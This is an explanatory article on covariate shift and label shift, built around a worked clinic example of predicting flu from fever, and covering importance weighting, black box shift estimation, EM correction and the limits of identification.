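# Covariate shift and label shift, and what changes when they hold only within subpopulations

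## What do covariate shift and label shift assume?

Covariate shift and label shift are two assumptions about how one population differs from another. Researchers rely on them when they want to apply a predictor trained on one population to a second, where they don't have the correct answers, or labels. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs may change, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. Under label shift, the distribution of labels may change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same.

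The training data come from the source population, P, and the predictor is used on the target population, Q. The predictor uses each case's features, x, to predict its label, y. The source data include both features and labels, but the target data usually include only features, because the labels are what we need to predict. A hospital, for example, would use a predictor because it doesn't already know every new patient's diagnosis.

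The two populations often differ because of who ends up in research data. In the 2017 Data Science Bowl, entrants trained predictors to tell from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, doubted that the winning entry was ready for hospitals. The people in the contest data were smokers with no recent problems such as pneumonia. Hospital patients are more varied, and some have diseases that a predictor could mistake for cancer on a scan.

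In a made-up example, a clinic wants to predict flu (y) from a single feature, whether the patient has a fever (x). Its patients fall into two segments, children and adults. A segment (s) can be any subpopulation, such as a country or a hospital in other problems.

| Source patients | Share | Have flu | Fever, if flu | Fever, if no flu | Flu, if fever | Flu, if no fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
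| Children | 50% | 20% | 90% | 30% | 42.9% | 3.4% |
| Adults | 50% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 20% | 75% | 20% | 48.4% | 7.2% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. Of 1,000 source patients, 500 are children. Of these children, 100 have flu, and 90 of those 100 have a fever. Another 120 of the 400 children without flu also have a fever, so 90 of the 210 feverish children have flu, or 42.9%. Fever is a stronger sign of flu in adults, because adults without flu seldom have a fever. A segment-blind predictor, which is not given the patient's age group, can at best use the bottom row and assign every feverish patient a 48.4% chance of flu. A segment-aware predictor, which is given the age group, assigns 42.9% to feverish children and 60% to feverish adults.

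Suppose a second clinic counts fevers but runs no flu tests, and finds that half its patients have a fever. Some other infection may be causing the fevers and nobody there has flu, or everybody may have a strain of flu that causes fever half the time. The fever count is consistent with both explanations, and counting more patients would only make the estimate of the fever rate more precise. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, states more generally that labelled source data and unlabelled target data hold no information about the probability of each label given the features in the target. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, likewise accept that a learner cannot succeed if the two populations may differ arbitrarily. Predicting labels in the target therefore requires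 an assumption about how Q is related to P.

Both standard assumptions tie them by holding one piece of the source distribution fixed. The joint distribution of features and labels splits into two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Dividing the joint probability P(x, y) = P(x|y) P(y) by P(x) gives Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x). We can use it to calculate the chance of flu given fever from the chance of fever given flu.

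- Covariate shift: Q(y|x) = P(y|x), while Q(x) may differ from P(x).
- Label shift: Q(x|y) = P(x|y), while Q(y) may differ from P(y).

For the flu clinic, leaving age aside, covariate shift means that 48.4% of feverish patients and 7.2% of the others have flu in the target too. Label shift means that 75% of the patients with flu and 20% of those without it have a fever there. (Label shift has several other names in the literature; Lee, Ma and Zhao (2023), in *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift*, list prior probability shift, target shift and class prior change.)

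If label shift holds and the flu rate rises from 20% to 50%, then by Bayes' rule the chance of flu given fever rises from 48% to 79%, so covariate shift fails. In this example, the two assumptions can both hold only if the distribution hasn't changed at all. By Bayes' rule, the ratio P(y|x) / P(x|y) equals P(y) / P(x). If both conditionals are the same in the source and the target, then so is this ratio for every pair of x and y that occurs. The probabilities of flu, no flu, fever and no fever must then all change by the same factor, and since the probabilities of flu and no flu add up to one, that factor is one.

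The argument requires every combination of feature and label to occur. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes an exception in which the features completely determine the label. P(y|x) is then always zero or one, however common each label becomes. The textbook says it is often still better to use label-shift methods in such cases, because labels are easier to handle than images or other high-dimensional features.

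### Origins

Survey statisticians had long known that a sampling procedure can distort the distribution of a sample. Hidetoshi Shimodaira named one form of this problem "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). "Covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature. He had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, and his main concern was a model too simple to express the true relation between x and y. He showed that with such a model and a large sample, it is best to weight each observation by how common its features are in the population relative to the sample. If the model is correct, unweighted fitting is best. In a comment for *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Shimodaira recalled that a listener at a Tokyo workshop had asked why it was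 called covariate shift, and admitted that the term had failed to convey its context.

Label shift has a more practical origin. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to correct a trained classifier for a change in how common the classes are, without retraining it. Saerens and Decaestecker recount in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* (2022) that the problem arose when they had to classify the pixels of remote-sensing images by land cover. The 2002 paper describes the correction for known class proportions as well known, and compares its method for unknown proportions with an existing standard one.

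A decade later, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues connected both assumptions to the direction of cause and effect in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). Schölkopf wrote in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that the work had begun with covariate shift and the intuition that a causal mechanism should stay the same when its inputs change. The group then noticed that many classifiers instead predict a cause from its effects.

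### The causal reading

In this terminology, prediction is causal when the features cause the label and anticausal when the label causes the features. Under a principle that Schölkopf and colleagues call independence of mechanism and input, the distribution of a cause carries no information about the process that turns the cause into its effect, so a change in the distribution is no reason to expect a change in the process. If x causes y, the process is P(y|x), and it should stay the same when P(x) changes, which is covariate shift. If y causes x, the process is P(x|y), and it should stay the same when P(y) changes, which is label shift.

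In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey illustrates the causal case with smoking habits and the risk of lung cancer five years later. A ban on smoking in public changes how many people smoke heavily, but it doesn't change the risk for someone who keeps smoking as before, if we ignore passive smoking, as Storkey does. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the anticausal case with handwritten digits. The intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the paper, and a computer infers the digit from the marks. Diagnosis from symptoms is also anticausal, as is the flu clinic example.

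The principle gives a reason to expect stability but doesn't guarantee it. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), Alexandari and colleagues give a disease outbreak as an example of label shift, provided that the disease produces similar symptoms however far it has spread. A new strain could easily violate that condition by changing both the number of cases and the symptoms.

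Deciding whether a task is causal or anticausal can also take some care. For images, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the picture beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. It might well change a dermatologist's label of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" if the dermatologist chose it by looking at the photograph, so predicting that label is causal. The natural assumption therefore differs between the two tasks, even though their features and medical question are almost identical. Other cases are less clear. A radiologist's report may draw on blood tests as well as the scan, and an expert's visual diagnosis may agree so closely with biopsies that it could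 be treated as a biopsy result. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer, and ask researchers to state what they assumed.

### The sampling reading

A second justification makes no use of causes and looks only at how cases got into the source data. Treat the target as the full population and the source as a selection from it, with v = 1 marking the cases that got in. Bayes' rule gives

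P(y|x) = Q(y|x) × Pr(v = 1 | x, y) / Pr(v = 1 | x)

If selection depends only on x, the fraction equals one and covariate shift holds. Label shift holds if selection depends only on y, by the same calculation with x and y exchanged.

Suppose the flu clinic tests everybody with a fever and one in ten of the rest, and keeps the tested patients as its source data. Feverish patients are then over-represented, but the proportion of them with flu is the same as among feverish people in the whole population. Covariate shift holds, even though flu causes fever and the causal reading pointed to label shift. Dockès and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a tumour's volume affects a CT image and researchers discard the noisy images. Selection depends only on the image, so covariate shift again holds in an anticausal problem. Which assumption holds therefore depends on what changed between the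 populations as well as on the causal direction, and a recruitment rule can change something different from what an epidemic changes.

Researchers often select data by label on purpose. Saerens and colleagues start from the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, however common it is outside the study. Similarly, when one class is rare, analysts sometimes discard records of the common class to even out the numbers. Storkey classes this as label shift of a known size, since the analyst chose the proportions.

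Many real selection rules fit neither pattern. In another simulated example from Dockès and colleagues, the CT image depends on the tumour's volume and on the dose of a contrast agent. The dose is not among the features, and patients who received a low dose rarely enter the dataset. A large tumour with a low dose can produce the same image as a small tumour with a high dose, but the source data mostly contain the second combination. The relation between image and volume in the source therefore does not hold in the target.

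### Common causes

The causal reading is straightforward when x and y are the only variables involved. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the two have no unobserved common cause. In medicine, age is an obvious candidate for such a cause because it affects both a person's measurements and their risk of many diseases.

A common cause s enters both conditionals as an average over its values:

P(y|x) = Σ P(s|x) P(y|x, s)

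P(x|y) = Σ P(s|y) P(x|y, s)

where each sum runs over the segments. When the target contains a different mix of segments, the weights P(s|x) and P(s|y) move, and both averages generally move with them. Nothing inside any segment has to change for this to happen.

In the flu table, age affects fever but not the flu rate, and even this milder dependence is enough to make both assumptions fail. Suppose children make up 80% of patients in the target instead of 50%, and the percentages within each age group stay the same. This is a segment-mix shift: only the proportions of the segments change. The chance of fever given flu rises from 75% to 84%, so label shift fails. The chance of flu given fever falls from 48.4% to 44.7%, so covariate shift fails too. The example also weakens Chow's argument for label shift between two distant populations, which is that a disease affects the body in the same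 way wherever people live. Even if that is true of each child and each adult, the populations will still differ in their symptoms if one is younger.

When a common cause of the features and the label changes, covariate shift holds more closely if the features reveal more about that cause. Covariate shift holds under any change in the mix of segments if P(y|x, s) is the same in every segment, and label shift does if P(x|y, s) is. Dockès and colleagues simulated a population in which age influences both the features and the disease, then made the target population older. They describe the result as close to covariate shift, and a flexible predictor carried over well, while one restricted to a straight-line boundary did poorly. A single yes-or-no fever feature reveals far less about age than the simulated features do. Each assumption also has a weaker version that applies only within segments,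 Q(y|x, s) = P(y|x, s) for covariate shift and Q(x|y, s) = P(x|y, s) for label shift, and a change in the age mix violates neither.

### Weights, overlap and identification

Almost all work on these assumptions uses the importance weight, which is the ratio of target to source probability, Q(x, y) / P(x, y). Multiplying a predictor's error on each source case by that case's weight, then averaging, gives its average error in the target. Computing the weight generally requires target labels, but each assumption cancels part of it. Chow shows that under covariate shift the shared factor P(y|x) cancels, leaving Q(x) / P(x). If 62% of target patients have a fever, against 31% in the source, each feverish source patient counts double and each of the others counts for 0.55. Under label shift the weight is Q(y) / P(y), which still depends on the unseen target labels.

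Weighting requires overlap, meaning that whatever can occur in the target must also occur in the source. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. Researchers can correct for having too few women by counting each one more heavily, but they can't correct this way for having none. Liu and Ziebart warn that when overlap is thin, a few source cases can receive enormous weights, and the fitted predictor then depends on chance features of those cases.

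A quantity is identified if the assumptions, together with unlimited data of the kind available, determine it uniquely. Assuming covariate shift or label shift doesn't guarantee this. Lee and colleagues construct a case with three possible labels and one yes-or-no feature in which label shift holds, yet a range of target label distributions produces the same feature distribution. Real datasets are also finite. Shai Ben-David, another contributor to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, calls covariate shift "practically vacuous" unless it comes with some restriction on how labels can depend on features. A fixed labelling rule might assign 1 to every case in the source and 0 to every case in the target, and the assumption would hold while the predictor learned nothing useful. His objection applies when features are so detailed that the same x almost never turns up twice, so it doesn't apply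 to a clinic that records only fever.

The other two concepts describe the predictor. It is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 48% of the patients it gives a 48% chance of flu have flu. The segment-blind fever predictor is calibrated in the source and stays calibrated under covariate shift, but it loses calibration under label shift once the flu rate changes.

A confusion matrix is a table of how often each true class receives each predicted class. If the clinic predicts flu for all patients with a fever and only for them, 75% of patients with flu and 20% of those without it receive that prediction. Predictions depend only on x, so under label shift these two rates are the same in the target. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this fact to estimate the target's label frequencies. The method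 works even with a biased or uncalibrated predictor, provided that the confusion matrix is invertible.

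## What does each assumption let us recover about the target population?

This example covers only children. In the source, 20% of the flu clinic's children have flu and 42% have a fever. A second clinic records fevers but doesn't test for flu, and 60% of its child patients have a fever. We want to estimate what share of the second clinic's child patients have flu.

Under covariate shift, a feverish child at the second clinic has the same 42.9% chance of flu as in the source, and a child without a fever has the same 3.4% chance. The flu rate is the average over the target's children:

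60% × 42.9% + 40% × 3.4% = 27.1%

Under label shift, 90% of the children with flu and 30% of the others have a fever at both clinics. If q is the target's flu rate, then

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.6

and q is 50%. Of every 100 children, 45 then have both flu and a fever, so 45 of the 60 feverish children have flu, or 75%.

| Children | Source | Target, under covariate shift | Target, under label shift |
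|---|---|---|---|
| Have a fever | 42% | 60% | 60% |
| Have flu | 20% | 27.1% | 50% |
| Flu, if fever | 42.9% | 42.9% | 75% |
| Flu, if no fever | 3.4% | 3.4% | 12.5% |
| Fever, if flu | 90% | 94.9% | 90% |
| Fever, if no flu | 30% | 47.0% | 30% |
| Errors of the rule "fever means flu" | 26% | 35.7% | 20% |

The last row is the share of children the clinic would misdiagnose if it diagnosed flu in every child with a fever and no one else. Under covariate shift, this rule does worse in the target, because more children have a fever and most of them still don't have flu. Under label shift it does better, so the clinic can't tell whether its rule has improved without choosing an assumption.

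### Covariate shift

When covariate shift holds and there is overlap, the true source probabilities P(y|x) are also the best possible predictions in the target, so they need no correction. Averages over the population, such as the flu rate or the error rate, do change.

Importance weights correct these averages. Let L(x, y) be the error on a case with features x and label y. Its average in the target is

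Σ Q(x) P(y|x) L(x, y) = Σ P(x) P(y|x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × L(x, y)

where the sums run over all x and y. For the children, the weight Q(x) / P(x) is 60/42 = 1.43 with a fever and 40/58 = 0.69 without. In the source, the rule "fever means flu" gives false alarms for 24% of children, all feverish, and misses flu in 2%, none of them feverish. Its error in the target is therefore 1.43 × 24% + 0.69 × 2% = 35.7%, as in the table.

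Whether the weights matter when fitting the predictor depends on what the predictor can express. If it can assign one probability to feverish children and another to the rest, weighting has no effect on it. All feverish source children get the same weight, so the proportion of them with flu stays at 42.9%. But if the predictor had to assign the same probability to every child, the best choice would be 20% for the unweighted source data and 27.1% for the weighted data, which is right for the target. Such a predictor is an extreme case of a misspecified model, meaning one that can't express the true relation between x and y.

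A more typical case is a straight line fitted to a curve, where the best line depends on which stretch of the curve most of the data come from. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) extended Shimodaira's result for such simple models to kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that includes both straight lines and very flexible curves. They proved that as the data grow, the fitted predictor approaches the function closest to the true relation among those the model can express, and that the weights determine how closeness is measured. Without weights, closeness is measured over the source population. If the model can express the true relation, the predictor approaches that relation under any weights.

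With a correct model, weighting can even do harm. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models with a fixed number of parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. They proved that if the model is correct, no method can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case, including methods that use the unlabelled target data. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, its excess error in the target is

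Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of source cases. I_P and I_Q are matrices called Fisher information, which measure how much a typical case from each population reveals about the parameters. If the populations are the same, the trace (Tr) is just the number of parameters. It grows when target predictions rely on parameters about which the source data reveal little. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues proved that weighted maximum likelihood is the optimal method in certain worst cases.

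It is less clear which result applies to large neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue that such models are flexible enough to count as approximately correct. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that flexibility reduces the need for weights, but point out that a class of smooth functions can't contain a relation that jumps. They also cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weighting affected a deep network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. A correct model is not always enough. Ge and colleagues discuss work on kernel methods by Ma and colleagues (2023), who obtained the best possible accuracy without weights when the ratio Q(x) / P(x) had an upper limit. When the ratio had no upper limit, they used weights capped at a maximum.

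We can also calculate the target's label frequencies in two ways. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) recommends averaging the source predictions over the target cases, as in the first calculation above. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) adds a second estimate, the weighted average of the source labels, and suggests it as a check on the first. Both give 27.1% for the children. With many features, errors in the estimated weights or predictions can make the two estimates differ.

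Both estimates require all the features for which covariate shift holds. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* calls covariate shift "a fragile notion" because it can fail when some features are dropped. If the chance of flu depends on fever and cough, and coughs become more common among feverish children, the chance of flu given fever alone will change. Covariate shift can also fail when the features are replaced with a yes-or-no prediction.

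### Estimating the weights

The weights are rarely known in advance, and estimating Q(x) and P(x) separately and dividing them is difficult when there are many features. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. Suppose we pool 1,000 children from each clinic. The pool contains 420 feverish children from the source and 600 from the target, so a good classifier gives a feverish child odds of 600 to 420, or 1.43, of coming from the target. This is the weight calculated above. If the samples differ in size, we must multiply the odds by the ratio of source to target sample size.

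In *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) used such odds to estimate a predictor's error in a new population. They also describe an estimate that needs no weights, in which an analyst uses the source data to model the expected error for each x, then averages it over the target cases. The rule "fever means flu" is wrong for 57.1% of feverish children and 3.4% of the others, and averaging these over the target again gives 35.7%.

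Their preferred method combines the two. It averages the modelled errors over the target, then adds a weighted average of the error model's residuals in the source. This estimate is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data it is right if either the model of the error or the model of the odds is right. It can also give valid confidence intervals with flexible machine-learning models that converge too slowly for either simpler estimate to do so. Morrison and colleagues applied it to a lung cancer predictor built on data from a screening trial, and their target was everyone in the US who was eligible for screening. The correction can use features that the predictor doesn't, which can help make covariate shift plausible.

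To make the classification easier, *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) first condenses the features into a shorter list of numbers, then trains the source-versus-target classifier on that list. The method assumes that some such list keeps all the information in the features that is relevant to the label, in both populations.

Liu and Ziebart warn that a few source cases can dominate, and this can happen even when the weights are known perfectly. Suppose that only 2% of source children had a fever, against 60% in the target. Each feverish source child would get a weight of 30. In a source sample of 1,000, about 20 children would then account for 60% of the total weight.

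Two remedies accept some bias in exchange for more stability. The first is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 removes the weights, 1 keeps them in full, and one half would reduce the weight of 30 to about 5.5. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this idea to Shimodaira's original paper. It also describes comparing candidate predictors by their weighted errors on held-out source data. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the power is hard to choose because the best value depends on how severe the shift is, how noisy the labels are and how wrong the model is, none of which the analyst knows. It proposes combining predictors fitted with different powers. The second remedy is to cap the weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that a well-chosen cap can make a predictor learn faster than it would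 with the true weights.

According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes that the density ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly, which leaves out weights that have no upper limit and must be estimated. The paper develops estimates for this case. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) studies how to estimate the target average of an unknown function from its values on source cases. No efficient method can do this in general, so the paper imposes regularity conditions on either the function or the two feature distributions.

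*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves a similar limit for prediction sets, which are lists or ranges of possible labels that should contain the true one with, say, 95% probability. Suppose we want 95% confidence that the set reaches that probability in the target, for any covariate shift and any finite sample of continuous data. The set must then include practically every conceivable label at least 90% of the time, which makes it useless. Qiu and colleagues settled for a guarantee that becomes accurate as the sample grows. They tested their method on HIV risk in South Africa, with urban and rural communities as the source and communities on the edges of cities as the target.

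### Label shift

Under label shift the predictions do need correcting, but there is no need to retrain the predictor. Start from Bayes' rule in the target, Q(y|x) = Q(x|y) Q(y) / Q(x). Label shift allows us to replace Q(x|y) with P(x|y), which by Bayes' rule in the source is P(y|x) P(x) / P(y). The result is

Q(y|x) = P(y|x) × [Q(y) / P(y)] × [P(x) / Q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every label, so we can drop it and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. The corrected prediction is therefore proportional to P(y|x) Q(y) / P(y).

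For the children, the weight Q(y) / P(y) is 50/20 = 2.5 for flu and 50/80 = 0.625 for no flu. In the source population, a feverish child has a 42.9% chance of flu and a 57.1% chance of no flu. Multiplying these by the weights gives 1.071 and 0.357, and dividing each by their sum gives 75% and 25%. For a child without a fever, the same calculation raises the chance of flu from 3.4% to 12.5%.

The formula requires Q(y), which leaves a trace in the features even though the target labels are unseen. Under label shift,

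Q(x) = Σ P(x|y) Q(y)

where the sum runs over the labels. The source data reveal P(x|y) and the target data reveal Q(x), so only the label frequencies Q(y) are unknown. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, proved that they are uniquely determined if the distributions P(x|y) are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them cancels out to zero unless every coefficient is zero. The reason is short. If two sets of label frequencies produced the same Q(x), subtracting one equation from the other would give a combination of the P(x|y) that cancels out. Independence then forces the two sets to be equal.

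With two labels, we can recover the label proportions if the features have different distributions under each label. Fever works because it is more common with flu than without. With three labels, different distributions are not always enough. Suppose some children have a cold instead of flu, and 60% of children with a cold have a fever. A fever rate of 60% could then mean that every child has a cold, or that half have flu and half have neither illness. Fever alone can't separate these possibilities because the fever rate for colds is halfway between the rates for the other two groups. A second feature, such as a runny nose, might. Lee and colleagues note that the features must be able to take at least as many values as there are labels, which is why their example with three labels and a yes-or-no feature has no unique answer.

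Lee and colleagues also found a way to estimate the average label in the target without estimating its whole distribution. Their method uses a score b(x) whose average among cases with label y is y. Label shift keeps that average the same in the target, so the average score over all target cases equals the average label. If we code flu as 1 and no flu as 0, the scores are 1.17 for a child with a fever and −0.5 for one without. In the target, 60% of children have a fever, so the average score is 0.6 × 1.17 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, which means half have flu. The method also works when the label is a quantity, such as a blood measurement. To choose an efficient score, Lee and colleagues use rough models of both Q(y) / P(y) and P(y|x), but the estimate stays valid for large samples even if both models are wrong.

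### Black box shift estimation

For features such as X-ray images, neither P(x|y) nor Q(x) is practical to estimate. Lipton and colleagues therefore replace the image with a predictor's output. Their example is a pneumonia predictor trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. One January, it starts to flag 5% of patients. The true rate may not be 5%, since the predictor makes mistakes, but we can estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake from the source data.

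Their method, black box shift estimation, has five steps:

1. Split the source data in two and train a predictor on one half.
2. Use the other half to fill in the confusion matrix C. The entry in row i and column j is the share of all cases that have predicted label i and true label j.
3. Run the predictor on the target data and record the share of cases that receive each predicted label. Call this list μ.
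4. Solve Cw = μ for w, the list of weights Q(y) / P(y).
5. Set any negative weights to zero, then retrain the predictor on the source data with these weights.

The equation in step 4 holds because label shift leaves the predictor's error rates within each true class unchanged. For the rule "fever means flu", the two equations are

0.18 w(flu) + 0.24 w(no flu) = 0.6

0.02 w(flu) + 0.56 w(no flu) = 0.4

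and the solution is the weights already found, 2.5 and 0.625. Under covariate shift the same calculation would be wrong. The flu rate would really be 27.1%, and the method would still report 50%, because the false alarm rate would have risen from 30% to 47% without anybody noticing.

Lipton and colleagues proved that with high probability the squared error of the estimated weights is at most

(c / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

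where c is a constant, k is the number of labels, and n and m are the numbers of held-out source cases and target cases. Leaving aside the logarithms, four times as much data of both kinds halves the error. The factor ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, makes large shifts harder to estimate. The quantity σ is the smallest singular value of C, which measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. It is 0.16 for the fever rule and would be 0.20 for a perfect test. Even a perfect predictor can't raise σ above the frequency of the rarest class in the source. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise anyone who can choose which cases to label to collect equal numbers from each class.

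The matrix C can lack an inverse even when the predictor is informative. A feverish child in the source has a 42.9% chance of flu, so a predictor that outputs only the more likely label never outputs flu, and one row of C is all zeros. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities instead. In the source, the average predicted probability of flu is 38.9% among children with flu and 15.3% among the others. In the target, the average over all children is 27.1%, halfway between the two, so half the children have flu. Under covariate shift, the flu rate would instead be 27.1%.

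### The EM algorithm

The older method, from Saerens and colleagues, uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting models when some of the data are missing, in this case the target labels. The algorithm starts with the source's label frequencies as its guess for the target's, Q(y). It then applies the correction formula to every target case using the current guess, and averages the corrected probabilities over all target cases to get the next guess. It repeats these two steps.

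For the children, EM's first guess is 20%. This guess requires no correction, so the first round averages the uncorrected predictions and gives 27.1%, the same answer as under covariate shift. But if the flu rate is 27.1%, each child's chance of flu is higher than the source prediction, and averaging the higher chances gives 33.6%. The next two rounds give 38.9% and 42.7%. The guess comes within one percentage point of 50% on the ninth round, and it would stay at 50% if it started there.

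*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* proves that this procedure can't get stuck at a wrong answer. The procedure maximises the likelihood of the target features, which is concave and so has no separate lower peaks.

EM treats the predicted probabilities as correct, so it needs a calibrated predictor. Suppose the predictor assigned feverish children a 60% chance of flu instead of 42.9%, and was right about the rest. EM would then estimate a flu rate of 62% in the target, however many children the clinic saw. Black box shift estimation would still estimate 50%, because it uses the confusion matrix to correct for the predictor's actual errors. Garg and colleagues bounded the error of EM by the sum of two terms. One is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of target cases. The other is proportional to the predictor's miscalibration,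 and more target data don't reduce it.

Neural networks are often miscalibrated, but we can adjust them with held-out source data. The usual adjustment, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, which makes it more or less confident overall. Alexandari and colleagues found in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this often left the network predicting some classes too frequently. When they added a separate correction for each class, EM generally did at least as well as black box shift estimation and its regularised version in tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and images of eyes with diabetic damage.

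They also changed where EM starts, estimating the source frequencies by averaging the predictor's probabilities instead of counting the source labels. The overconfident fever predictor assigns source children a 27.2% chance of flu on average, although only 20% have it. Using 27.2% instead of 20% as P(flu) lowers the target estimate from 62% to 53%, because the error in the source frequency partly cancels the error in the predictor's probabilities.

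EM does better than black box shift estimation once the predictor is calibrated, and Garg and colleagues traced the advantage to the information that a confusion matrix discards. For example, a patient with a 51% chance of flu and one with a 99% chance both count as "predicted flu". When they gave EM only the information in the confusion matrix, it did about as well as black box shift estimation. With the full calibrated probabilities, its mean squared error was between a half and a tenth as large, depending on the size of the shift. For the children, the two methods agree exactly because there is only a single yes-or-no feature, so the confusion matrix discards nothing.

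*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still ranks EM with class-by-class calibration as the most accurate existing method in experiments. It adds that the predictor must be reasonably accurate as well as calibrated, and says later work rarely mentions this condition. Calibration alone is not enough because, if 20% of children in the source have flu, a predictor that assigns every child a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated there, but its output would be the same at any target flu rate.

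### Small samples and contaminated data

The figures for the children so far assume that the fever rates are known exactly. If the second clinic has seen only 100 children, its 60% fever rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Under covariate shift, the flu rate is then between about 23% and 31%. Under label shift, it is between 34% and 66%, even if the source rates are exact. The label shift range is wider because each extra percentage point of fever implies 1.7 points more flu, compared with 0.4 under covariate shift. The narrower range isn't evidence for covariate shift, because each range is calculated by assuming that its kind of shift holds.

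Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show how this uncertainty can spoil later calculations. In their simulations with 100 source cases and 100 target cases, prediction sets that treated the estimated weights as exact contained the true label much less often than the intended 90% of the time. They instead calculate a range for each weight. They put a confidence interval around every entry of C and μ, then use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each weight consistent with those intervals. The ranges are valid at any sample size, and Li and colleagues proved that they are never wider than those from an earlier method, which solves Cw = μ with intervals in place of numbers. In tests on news articles, photographs and driving scenes, they also led to smaller prediction sets.

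Target data may also include cases that match none of the source classes. Suppose 5% of the second clinic's children have a fever from an infection that the first clinic never saw, and label shift holds for the rest, half of whom have flu. The overall fever rate is then 62% instead of 60%, and the estimated flu rate is 53%. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proved that such damage is limited in general for the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is what EM computes. If the predictor is otherwise perfect and a fraction λ of the target cases are foreign, the squared error in the label frequencies is, with high probability, at most a constant times

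λ + k log(m/k) / m

The bound holds whatever the foreign cases look like. Its constant depends on how well the features separate the classes, so the estimate can still be very poor when the classes are nearly linearly dependent. Because λ doesn't shrink as the sample grows, a larger sample does little to protect a hospital with a few per cent of foreign cases. Lecestre also bounds the effect of an imperfect predictor, which gives some theoretical support to earlier experiments where EM worked well with predictors that were only roughly right.

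Less is known when the label is a continuous quantity, because Q(y) / P(y) is then a curve instead of a short list of weights. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) notes that earlier theory either assumed this curve was known or did not work out how to tune its estimate to the sample size. The paper derives error rates for estimating the curve from finite samples and shows how errors in that estimate affect a predictor trained with the resulting weights.

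## Can data show which assumption holds?

The second clinic's fever records fit both a flu rate of 27% under covariate shift and a rate of 50% under label shift. Unlabelled target data can sometimes rule out label shift, but they can't confirm either assumption.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general form of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. When we know the source distribution and the target's feature distribution exactly, we can work out the target accuracy of every predictor if and only if our assumptions leave a single candidate for Q(y|x).

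If one candidate remains, we can combine it with Q(x) to calculate any predictor's error. If two remain, A and B, we can construct a predictor whose error depends on which is true. Wherever the candidates disagree, this predictor outputs the label that A makes less likely than B does, so it is wrong more often if A is true. In the flu example, label shift implies a higher chance of flu than covariate shift does, whether or not a child has a fever. With label shift as A, the predictor therefore always outputs "no flu". It is wrong for 50% of children under label shift and 27.1% under covariate shift.

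### Two error rates from the same data

Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single feature that follows a bell curve in each class. The feature could be a child's temperature, for example. Half the children in the source data have flu, and their temperatures average 39 °C. The others average 37 °C, and the standard deviation is 1 °C in both groups. Nobody has tested the children in the target data for flu, but their temperatures follow a mixture of the same two curves, with 80% from the 39 °C curve and 20% from the 37 °C curve.

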